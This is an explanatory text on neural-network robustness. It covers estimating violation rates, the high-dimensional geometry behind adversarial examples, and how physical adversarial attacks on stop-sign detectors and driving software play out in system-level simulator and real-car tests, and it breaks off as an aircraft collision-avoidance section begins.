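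By the $3/n$ rule, the 8 properties that plain sampling missed probably have violation rates below 3 in 10 billion.

The estimates can also reveal changes that a yes-or-no answer hides. Webb and colleagues measured violation rates around 50 test images while an MNIST classifier was being trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Violations at radius 0.2 became rarer during training, but violations at radius 0.3 started to become more common after about 20 passes through the training data.

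An estimate of zero from this method doesn't prove that there are no violations. The program stops when its running estimate falls below a chosen limit, and its small random steps may never reach an isolated violating region if scores farther away don't indicate where it is. Webb and colleagues also say that the violation rate may be the wrong measure when there is an effective adversary.

### Robustness to most changes

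If the violation rate is what matters, a specification can set a limit for it instead of demanding that it be zero. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, call this probabilistic robustness. For an image $x$ with label $y$, a classifier $h$ and a tolerance $\rho$, the condition is

$$\Pr_{\delta}\bigl[h(x+\delta) \ne y\bigr] \le \rho,$$

where $\delta$ is a random change from the norm ball. With $\rho = 0.01$, the classifier may mislabel up to 1% of the ball around each image. One counterexample doesn't refute this condition.

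Robey and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with this aim and tested it with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. It labelled 93.82% of the test images correctly, 93.77% with random noise added, and 0.71% under an attack that repeatedly adjusts the image to increase the network's error. 88.55% of the images met the condition at $\rho = 0.01$, meaning that the classifier gave the right label on an estimated 99% or more of the ball around the image. At least 87.8% of the images therefore met this condition and still had a counterexample in their ball.

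How the network built by Robey and colleagues compares with others depends on which images are counted. They also tested a network produced by adversarial training, in which engineers attack the training images and teach the network to label the altered versions correctly. That network withstood the attack on 47.07% of the test images, but only 82.32% met the condition at $\rho = 0.01$, so by that measure it looks worse than their own.

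In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that this calculation includes images that the network misclassifies even without noise. The adversarially trained network got only 84.38% of the unaltered images right, so it could hardly have reached 88%. Dividing each network's pass rate by its accuracy on unaltered images gives about 94% for Robey and colleagues' network and 98% for the adversarially trained one, which reverses their ranking. Both calculations are useful, because Robey and colleagues measure how often a network is both correct and stable, while Zhang and colleagues measure how stable its correct answers are.

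*PRBench* applies the second calculation to 229 networks trained on seven image collections. Its results for three networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 are typical. The last two columns give the average share of random changes that leave a correct answer correct.

| Training | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under a 20-step attack | Still correct with noise up to 0.03 | Still correct with noise up to 0.12 |
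|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0.05% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 49.46% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The attack defeats the standard network on practically every image, but mild random noise changes only about 2.4% of its correct answers. Adversarial training reduces this to about 0.4%, although it is designed to resist attacks rather than noise. Training with random noise reduces it to 0.9% but does almost nothing against attacks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and that the reverse does not hold. They tentatively suggest that separate training methods aimed at random changes may be largely unnecessary in practice.

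"For free" leaves out the 11 percentage points of ordinary accuracy that the adversarially trained network gave up in this example. We can estimate roughly how often each network would be right with noise by multiplying its accuracy on unaltered images by the share of answers that stay correct when noise is added. With noise up to 0.03, this gives 92.6% for standard training, 93.3% for training with noise, and 83.5% for adversarial training. With noise up to 0.12, it gives about 80% for adversarial training and 45% for standard training. Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy therefore depends on how much noise the system will encounter.

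The violation rate also depends on the kind of noise. Zhang and colleagues tested the standard network at a nominal radius of 0.1 with three noise distributions. The network changed 38% of its correct answers under uniform noise, 56% under Gaussian noise and 57% under Laplace noise. None of these is the operating distribution of a real camera, whose images are also affected by things like blur, rain and dirt on the lens.

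### Faults that take thousands of years to appear

A fault in conventional software may cause errors only very rarely. Littlewood and Strigini report that in Adams's 1984 analysis of failures in large IBM software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Jones (2020) notes in *What do we know about software reliability?* that few collections of fault data record how much people used the software. Adams had this information because IBM charged its customers by machine use.

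Many of the faults were rare, but these didn't cause most of the failures. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, summarise Adams as finding that a small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures in use. Removing one of the 5,000-year faults would have made no noticeable difference to a customer with a single machine, but if 10,000 machines ran the same program continuously, the fault would cause about two errors a year across all of them.

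Faults that cause frequent failures also tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system, whose engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The engineers had already removed most of the common faults, so each later fix did less to improve the program.

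How someone found a violation is therefore important evidence of how common it is. A violation that appears early in random testing probably belongs to a large or heavily used part of the input space. One that a verifier found after years of trouble-free use may be rare, like a 5,000-year fault, or it may lie in a region where the system has not yet been used.

### Rare failures and heavy use

How often a failure occurs depends on the amount of use as well as the rate. If each use fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ uses is

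$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}.$$

Littlewood and Strigini discuss an example from civil aviation, the requirement that a critical aircraft system have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. They calculate that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years. They consider the requirement reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems and the risks add up.

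A popular online service can accumulate uses much faster. With a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per use and a billion uses a day, $pN$ is 1, and the chance of at least one failure in a day is $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 63%. Over a week it is 99.9%. A single user who tried the service 1,000 times would have a one-in-a-million chance of seeing a failure.

The 63% figure depends on failures being independent. If thousands of people upload the same failure-causing picture on the same day, the failures will cluster. The average would still be one failure a day, but more days would have none and a few would have many.

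## How can an error lie close to almost every input and almost never occur by chance?

The standard network in *PRBench* withstood most mild random noise but almost no attacks. Much of this gap comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. An attacker can move an image straight towards the nearest error, while random noise spreads its changes over thousands of directions, so very little of it moves the image towards that error.

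### A flat boundary

The decision boundary is the surface where a network's answer changes. Suppose that it is flat near some image and lies at an $L_2$ distance $r$ from it. Now add random noise of total length $s$ to the image, which consists of $d$ numbers. Since the noise has no preferred direction, each of $d$ perpendicular directions gets an equal share of the squared length on average, $s^2/d$. The noise therefore typically moves the image about $s/\sqrt{d}$ towards the boundary or away from it. When $d$ is large, this movement follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) almost exactly, so

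$$\Pr[\text{noise crosses the boundary}] \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r\sqrt{d}}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

In two dimensions, a random step fifty times as long as the distance to a straight line crosses the line about 49% of the time. A 224-by-224 colour image has $d = 150{,}528$ dimensions, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. Suppose the boundary is 0.5 away. An attacker needs a change of length 0.5, or about 0.0013 per number if spread evenly. Random noise of length 25 is fifty times as long, but it typically moves the image only 25/388, or 0.064, along the shortest line to the boundary. To cross, it would have to move the image 7.8 times as far, and the probability of that is about $4 \times 10^{-15}$. A tester who ran a million noisy copies a second would wait more than seven years, on average, for the first error.

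Noise of length 100 crosses the same boundary about 2.6% of the time. Making the noise four times as strong therefore makes errors about six trillion times as common. But noise this strong changes each number in the picture by about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes it very grainy.

The formula is an approximation, but Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove an upper limit. If the noisy images are spread evenly over a ball of radius $s$, the probability of crossing a flat boundary is at most

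$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{r^2}{s^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

For noise of length 25 in the example, this is about $4 \times 10^{-14}$. That is ten times the estimate above but still far too small for random testing to detect.

### From noise errors to adversarial distance

The same calculation works in reverse. Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ adds an independent normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number, so its total length is close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Putting this length into the formula cancels the dimension. If a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies are errors, a flat boundary must lie at distance

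$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example with noise of scale $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, which puts the nearest error 0.23 away. In three dimensions, typical noise of this scale has length 0.17, so the nearest error is farther away than most noisy copies. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, typical noise has length 5.5, more than twenty times the distance to the nearest error.

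An adversarial example at distance 0.23 can therefore look alarming but indicate no more than a 1% error rate in fairly heavy noise. If the boundary were at distance 0.5, the error rate in the same noise would be about 3 in 10 million.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula predicts the distance to the nearest error in several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise scale that produced a 1% error rate and used a repeated-step attack to search for the nearest error. Most of the measured distances were close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors farther away than predicted. The attack can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

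Even where the formula works, it estimates the distance only to the kind of error that the noise produced. Ford and colleagues added noise of scale 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, and an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest "poodle", and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any class found a much closer error, at 0.024, which the network classified as an indri, a kind of lemur.

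If a defence moves the boundary farther from the inputs, errors in noise should usually become rarer. Ford and colleagues checked several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy in noise. Measuring accuracy in noise is therefore an easy first test of a new defence.

But errors in noise can be a poor guide to adversarial distance when a network's boundary is far from flat, as it is for one adversarially trained MNIST network. That network resists small $L_\infty$ changes but classifies only 78.2% of images correctly in Gaussian noise of scale 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues explain that it seems to have learned to turn each pixel black or white according to a threshold. Small changes rarely move a pixel past the threshold, but large noise often does.

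### Curved boundaries

For a boundary of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result. Let $E$ be the set of all inputs that the network gets wrong, and let $\mu$ be the share of noisy images that fall in it. The inequality gives a minimum for the share of noisy images within distance $\epsilon$ of an error:

$$\Pr[\text{distance to } E \le \epsilon] \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

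A flat boundary gives exactly this minimum. No other shape with the same error rate, such as a curved boundary or scattered errors, can keep the errors farther from most of the noisy images.

If only one noisy image in a million is an error, again with $\sigma = 0.1$, then half of all noisy images must lie within 0.48 of an error, and 99% within 0.71. By comparison, two noisy copies of the same photograph are typically about 7.8 apart in 3,072 dimensions. So almost every noisy image can be close to an error even though a random draw almost never produces one. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all the probability lies close to any set that isn't extremely improbable.

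The inequality concerns distances from the noisy images, not from the original photograph. A network could be right everywhere within 5.71 of the photograph and wrong everywhere beyond it. In 3,072 dimensions with $\sigma = 0.1$, about 1% of noisy copies would fall outside this sphere, and the typical noisy copy would be only about 0.16 from an error. But the photograph would be 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times as far as it would be from a flat boundary with the same error rate. An error rate in noise is therefore proof that noisy images have nearby adversarial examples, but only suggestive evidence that the clean image has one.

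Ford and colleagues compared five networks with the limit from the inequality. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and searched for an error near each copy. The median distance to the nearest error found was already close to the largest that each network's error rate allows. For errors to be much farther from noisy images, the networks would have to make far fewer errors on noisy images. With noise of scale 0.6, a median distance above 5 requires an error rate below $10^{-15}$.

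Current training methods may not get near such rates. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of scale 0.15. It classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise.

### Two concentric spheres

Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs, so it's hard to tell how much of the effect comes from geometry. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, therefore built an artificial task whose data distribution they knew exactly. The inputs were random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network had to tell which sphere a point was on. A perfect classifier only needs to compute the point's distance from the centre.

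A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. An attack then moved points along their own sphere, so the correct answer never changed. On the inner sphere, it found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

These errors are therefore valid inputs on the sphere itself, and the label stays the same. By the $3/n$ rule, fewer than about 3 in 10 million points on the inner sphere are errors.

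Gilmer and colleagues explain this with another isoperimetric inequality. Among all error sets that cover a given share of the sphere, the one that keeps errors farthest away on average is a single round cap. Almost all the area of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, so even a small cap has to extend nearly to the equator. In $n$ dimensions, a classifier with error rate $\mu$ on the inner sphere has an average distance to the nearest error of at most about

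$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With $n = 500$, the limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million, so cutting errors ten-thousandfold only doubles the limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, with different amounts of data. Whenever a network made enough errors to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the limit for its error rate.

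One network design shows how a classifier can be wrong in so many places without random tests finding an error. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched or squeezed by a different amount along each of 500 axes. The classifier is perfect if the ellipsoid fits between the two spheres along every axis. After training on a million points, the ellipsoid failed to fit along most axes. Gilmer and colleagues report 325 such axes with an estimated error rate of $10^{-20}$ in one place, and 394 with a rate of $10^{-11}$ in another. The network misclassifies points very near a badly fitted axis. But a random point's coordinates are spread over all 500 axes, so the effects of the ellipsoid being too wide along some and too narrow along others cancel out.

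With unlimited training data, the same design learned a boundary that fitted along every axis, and its adversarial examples disappeared. The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors.

On MNIST, the clean error rate explains much less about how close the errors are. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contains 1% of the images but is, on average, 6.59 away from an image. An ordinary network they trained misclassified only 0.7% of images, but its nearest errors were 1.3 away on average, about five times closer than the geometry of the data requires.

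### Random noise on trained image networks

Sutton and colleagues compared attacks with random noise on the same images. They trained networks to distinguish pairs of classes from three collections of small images, and tested two existing ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on 20,480 photographs. For each correctly classified image, they computed the direction in which the network's error increases fastest and looked for the shortest step in that direction that changed the answer. When they found one, they tried 2,000 random changes to the original image, drawn from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the step's length.

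The last three columns of the table show how many of the attackable images changed class under at least one of the 2,000 random changes. The figures for the small images are medians over several pairs of classes.

| Test images | Numbers per image | Attack succeeds | Noise up to 2 times the attack | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
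| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

Noise twice as long as the attack almost never works, and even noise ten times as long fails on the largest images. The flat-boundary formula predicts this pattern but not the measured rates. For CIFAR-10 with noise ten times as long as the attack, it predicts success on about 0.003% of images, but the measured rate is 40.6%.

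Part of the reason is probably that the attack tries only one direction, so the true boundary may be closer than the measured distance. For CIFAR-10, the formula would roughly match if the boundary were a little over three-fifths as far away as the attack found. On ImageNet, the formula predicts practically no successes, so for the few images that did change class, the boundary must be much closer than the attack found, or far from flat.

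Only $r\sqrt{d}/s$ matters in the formula, so random noise can still find errors in high dimensions if $r$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. Sutton and colleagues analyse such a case, where two classes fill the two halves of a ball and touch along the flat face. Typical points then lie so close to the boundary that random noise of a fixed length keeps crossing it however many dimensions there are. If the halves are separated by any fixed gap, the probability of crossing falls towards zero as dimensions are added. Random tests can therefore miss the remaining errors when typical inputs have a safety margin around them.

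These results apply to noise with no preferred direction, but many everyday changes do have one. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on images with heavy Gaussian noise, and it got 57% right. Saving those images as compressed JPEG files cut accuracy to 10%, although people can hardly see the difference and nobody had designed the compression to fool the network. A tester who tried only random noise would have badly underestimated how often this network fails on ordinary files.

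### Do real images meet the assumptions?

The flat-boundary formula and the Gaussian inequality describe noise that a tester adds to an image, so they don't depend on how photographs are distributed, but other theorems do. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues proved one that treats images as points in a cube, with each coordinate between 0 and 1. It applies to any class to which the classifier assigns less than half of the cube. If the images of that class were spread evenly over the cube, at least 99.3% of them would be misclassified or have an adversarial example within distance 1. This would hold for every possible classifier, including a perfect one.

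But photographs of cats don't fill the cube evenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, discusses a similar theorem for spheres and concludes that it probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, describe data to which such theorems do not apply. Suppose almost all images of each class lie in a small region, and the regions are more than $2\epsilon$ apart. A classifier can then give the right label to everything within $\epsilon$ of each region, so almost no image has an adversarial example within that distance. They also prove a partial converse. If a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. People easily recognise slightly altered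 photographs, which suggests that natural images are concentrated in this way.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tried to measure this concentration in pictures of seeds, pictures of food and AI-generated images. For each class, they calculated the volume of a box drawn around its images and aligned with the directions in which those images vary most. For the seeds, the typical side of the box was 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.054 at 96 by 96, compared with 1 for the whole cube.

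For a class this concentrated, at 96 by 96 pixels, Shafahi and colleagues' theorem guarantees adversarial examples only at distances above about 160. The cube's longest diagonal is 166, so the theorem is useless here.

The boxes may be too small, however. Each seed class had only 300 original photographs, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made about 30,000 images from them by flipping, cropping and filtering. At 96 by 96 pixels, there are barely more images than dimensions, so some sides of the box probably look shorter than they are. The class would still have to be vastly more spread out than they estimated for the theorem to apply at the small distances attackers use.

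The networks were still vulnerable to attack even though the theorem didn't apply to them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, including adversarially trained ones, at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400, and measured how large a change was needed to attack 90% of the correctly classified images. For the most robust food classifier, the typical change per number fell from 0.018 at the lowest resolution to 0.0075 at the highest. The other two image collections showed the same trend, and the researchers conclude that attacks get easier as the number of dimensions grows. They leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of neural networks.

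"Easier" here refers to the change per number. The total length of the change to the food pictures, which is the $L_2$ distance, rose from about 2.0 to 5.2 because the larger pictures contain 39 times as many numbers, so by that measure the high-resolution classifier was harder to attack. The change per number is probably the better guide to what people would notice.

Under either measure, if the boundary is flat, random noise becomes a worse substitute for an attack as resolution rises. Noise must be about 48 times as long as the shortest successful attack to cross the boundary 1% of the time at 64 by 64 pixels, and about 298 times as long at 400 by 400.

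## When does an error in one component harm the whole system?

A wrong output does harm only if the rest of the system acts on it. In an automated car, the network that detects stop signs passes its output to other software, which may correct a mistake, ignore it or act on it. The severity of the mistake therefore depends on the rest of the car as well as the network.

A component-level test checks one network's output, for example by counting the video frames in which it misses a sign. A system-level test checks what the vehicle does when all its software is running and each movement changes what the camera sees next. Component-level tests are much easier to run. The survey *SoK* (2022) lists 63 attacks and defences in automated driving, and researchers had tested only 16 of them at the system level. Among those involving camera object detection, the most studied component, the share is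 7.4%. *AD²* (2026) still describes closed-loop robustness research on end-to-end driving systems as very limited.

### From a camera frame to the brakes

The camera takes 20 or 30 pictures a second. The detector, a neural network, marks and labels the objects it finds in each picture. The tracker links these detections from one picture to the next and keeps a list of the objects around the car. The planner uses the list to choose a path and a speed, and the controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

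The tracker absorbs many single-frame errors. It adds an object to the list only after the detector has found it in several frames in a row, and drops it only after the detector has missed it in $R$ frames in a row. If the detector misses a sign with probability $q$ in each frame, independently of the other frames, the chance that it misses the sign in $R$ given consecutive frames is

$$q^R.$$

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) considers a tracker with $R = 60$, or two seconds of video. If misses were independent, even a detector that missed the sign in 90% of frames would have only a 0.2% chance of missing it in all 60. The true chance is probably higher, because glare or a bad viewing angle can last for many frames.

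A tracker can also be a weak point. In the same paper's experiments, an attack on the tracker could succeed every time after altering as few as three frames.

Later stages can also override the network's output. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested printed patterns on complete driving programs in CARLA, a driving simulator. Some patterns, meant to make the car steer wrongly, bent the network's planned path the wrong way in two programs, TCP and NEAT, but the car still followed its route. TCP compares the planned direction with the next GPS point on the route and uses the GPS direction if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched this rule off, the car left its lane. NEAT resisted the attack even without its own rules, probably because of its controller.

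Other patterns, meant to stop the car, worked on all three programs tested. This is probably because a GPS route shows which way the road goes but not whether it is clear ahead, so the program can't use the route to override an unnecessary stop.

### Altered stop signs in a simulator

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks on stop-sign detectors would make a car run a stop sign. They printed five altered signs based on three earlier papers and filmed them beside a real road at distances from 45 m down to 4 m. They measured how often four detectors found the signs in each of nine distance ranges.

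The rest of the experiment took place in a simulator. The program started from the sign's true position and randomly deleted detections at the rate measured on the real road for the same distance from the sign. A tracker, a planner and a controller, partly taken from existing driving software, drove the car. It approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs per setting.

The altered signs fooled the detectors between 5.2% and 71.2% of the time, depending on the sign and the detector. But at speeds where the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign, no altered sign made it cross the stop line in any run.

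The measurements for one detector, YOLOv5, show why.

| Distance to the sign | Frames in which YOLOv5 found the plain sign | Frames in which it found the altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% |
| 35–40 m | 25.3% | 0% |
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% |
| 4–5 m | 100% | 91.2% |

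A car moving at speed $v$ and braking at a constant rate $a$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2a$. With firm braking of 6 m/s², this is about 15 m at 30 mph and 20 m at 35 mph. The detector found the altered sign in most frames before the car reached these distances, so the tracker was already following the sign when the car needed to brake. The attack worked best beyond 25 m, where the car did not yet need to brake.

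The component-level score for this sign, 41.0%, is its average miss rate over the nine ranges, including distances where the detector can't find an ordinary sign either. The same average for the plain sign is 26%. The attack with the highest score, 71.2%, was on YOLOv2, which has an average miss rate of 66% for the plain sign, so the attack added only about five percentage points to the misses that distance already caused.

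### Attacks designed for the whole system

Wang and colleagues then redesigned some of the attacks to account for the whole system, including the car's braking distance. They again printed the signs, filmed them and used the footage in the simulator. The car ran the sign in about 70% of simulations on average, up from zero. The table excludes speeds at which the car also ran plain signs.

| Detector | Component success, original attack | Component success, redesigned attack | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
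|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% | – | – |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The original attacks caused no violations in any of these six settings. Success against the component rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points, but the extra misses came at distances that mattered for braking. The lack of violations under the original attacks therefore did not prove that the tracker and planner would protect the car from other attacks.

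Whether the attack made the car run the sign also depended on how hard the car could brake. At 35 mph with YOLOv5, the original attack never did so when the car could brake at 6 m/s². In a further test, the researchers limited braking to 3.4 m/s², which raises the stopping distance from about 20 m to 36 m. The car then ran the sign in 20% of runs with one tracker's settings and 50% with another's.

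Even a patterned T-shirt used unmodified from an earlier paper's attack led to simulated collisions with pedestrians. Averaged over three detectors and three speeds, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original shirt and 82% with a redesigned one. The comparison has no ordinary shirt as a control, so a weak detector may have caused some of these collisions.

### Tests on commercial cars

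Several of the same researchers later tried stop-sign and speed-limit attacks on cars that people can buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent car models from popular brands on the roof of a parking structure. They didn't have access to the cars' software, so they made the altered signs using publicly available detectors. They tested each of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack three times.

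The car recognised the altered sign every time in 28 of the combinations and missed it every time in the other two, both of which involved the stop-sign function of the same car. The papers that introduced these two attacks reported success rates of only 19% and 46% against detectors other than the ones used to make the signs. A component-level test on one detector can therefore understate the danger to a particular car as well as overstate it.

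One reason for the many failures may be that three of the four cars kept detected signs in memory. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been, and these three cars still registered it. A car with this memory needs to detect a sign only once, so a single success is enough for an attacker using a fake sign, while an attacker hiding a real one has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it.

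Suppose that the car has $m$ separate chances to detect a sign and that the attack succeeds with probability $f$ at each one, independently of the others. Then

$$\Pr[\text{real sign stays hidden}] = f^m, \qquad \Pr[\text{fake sign appears}] = 1-(1-f)^m.$$

With $f = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the fake-sign attack succeeds 97% of the time, so a memory that protects the car from missed signs also makes it more vulnerable to false ones.

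Wang and colleagues used a version of these formulas to re-evaluate older attacks. For three hiding attacks, average component success rates of 57%, 87% and 48% fell to 7%, 45% and 5% when memory was included. The paper that described the second attack also described a fake-sign attack, which was about a third as successful as the hiding attack by the usual component measure but more successful with memory included, at 88% against 45%. These results are still estimates, and the formulas may make hiding look harder than it is. If the attack tends to succeed or fail for a whole approach, for instance because of the lighting, the chance of hiding the sign is closer to $f$ than to $f^m$.

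The tests on the cars themselves probably also made signs easier to detect, because the researchers drove at 5 mph for safety. At that speed, a car has about 22 seconds to detect a sign 50 m away, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The tests recorded only whether the dashboard showed the sign at the right time, so they don't show whether any car would have braked or crashed.

### What a system-level test must contain

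Evidence about severity has to come from the full pipeline, in a realistic scenario, with a measure of harm such as collisions.

The full pipeline includes emergency systems and the driver. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, studied OpenPilot, a program that steers and controls the speed of ordinary cars under a driver's supervision. In a simulator, they inserted errors directly into the network's output and added emergency braking, limits on acceleration commands and a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds. At the test speed of 50 mph, a car travels 56 m in that time, so the driver may react too late to correct a sudden error.

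Emergency braking depends on the time to collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. If the system gets this distance from the fooled network and the estimate is too high, the brakes come on too late. A separate sensor doesn't share the network's error, and Chen and colleagues conclude that independent sensors are critical for emergency braking. A test may overstate the danger if it leaves out sensors the car has, or understate it if it assumes sensors the car lacks.

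The choice of scenario can also decide the result. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, an early simulator study, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on the road in front of two driving networks. Some patterns caused crashes on right turns, but driving straight was fairly safe, so anyone who had tested only straight roads would have found little danger.

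Measuring harm is harder than measuring errors, even with real hardware. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, attacked small research vehicles moving at 1 to 2 metres per second, with ten trials per attack. A simple attack on the camera images raised the average steering deviation from 0.018 to 0.272 on the vehicle's own scale, and a stronger one raised it to 0.419. The attacks changed how a physical vehicle steered, but the researchers acknowledge that their measurements don't show whether it would have left its lane or hit anything. The attacks also assume that someone has already broken into the vehicle's software, and whether anyone would do that is a question of exploitability.

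Collision rates are more informative, provided the test also reports them without the attack. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a printed pattern raised one planner's collision rate from 8.3% to 25.0% on one driving log. Without the first figure, a reader might have blamed the pattern for all the collisions. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports closed-loop tests of newer driving models that combine vision and language. Some of these models drove off the road so often without an attack that the attack's effect was hard to measure. An attack sometimes prevented one kind of accident while causing another, because it kept the car away from the place where the first would have happened.

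### Simulators and small samples

Most of this evidence comes from simulators because crashing real cars is expensive. The 2023 stop-sign study simulated driving on only one map, at noon on a sunny day. Its program also deleted each detection independently, so long runs of misses may have been rarer than they are on a road. Wang and colleagues say that the effect of their redesigned attacks on real cars remains unclear.

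A simulator can also make an attack look easier than it would be on a real road. CARLA's daylight bleached the colours of Wong and colleagues' patterns, so they turned off lighting effects on the patterns, which would be impossible on a real road.

The small number of runs also limits the conclusions. If an attack fails in all of ten independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 26%. After three failures in three runs, as for each of the 28 unsuccessful combinations on commercial cars, the bound is 63%. In the 2023 study, the measured detection rates help explain the zero success rates, so the evidence against those attacks doesn't come only from the ten runs. But ten runs can't establish that a car is safe enough for public roads, where even a 1% chance of running a stop sign would be intolerable.

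Small samples can also make an attack look more important than it is. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a driving program mistake T-shirts for a stop sign. They dressed simulated pedestrians in shirts with an adversarial pattern hidden in a picture of a red flower. A single pedestrian never made the car stop in ten runs, but two pedestrians walking alongside the car made it stop in five out of ten.

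In the control runs, two walking pedestrians with the plain flower on their shirts stopped the car three times out of ten, and two in ordinary shirts stopped it once. Two wearing the adversarial pattern stopped it five times. If the pattern worked no better than the plain flower, a difference at least as large as five against three would still appear about 65% of the time, so the experiment gives almost no evidence that the pattern works better. The same calculation gives 14% for five against one, the comparison with ordinary shirts. For five against zero, the comparison with a single walking pedestrian, it gives about 3%, which is some evidence that two walking pedestrians are more likely than one to stop the car.

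## What did the counterexamples in aircraft collision avoidance show?

ACAS Xu is a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. An early neural network version is one of the most popular test cases in verification research. Researchers have shown that it violates some specifications about individual outputs, bounded how often it violates one of them, and found collisions in closed-loop simulations.

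### Five inputs, five advisories and 45 networks

The designers first worked out the best advisory for every situation in advance and stored the results in a 2-gigabyte table. Engineers then trained networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe the result. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and takes five inputs:

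- the distance between the two aircraft
- the direction of the other aircraft (the intruder) as seen from the protected aircraft (the ownship)
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed

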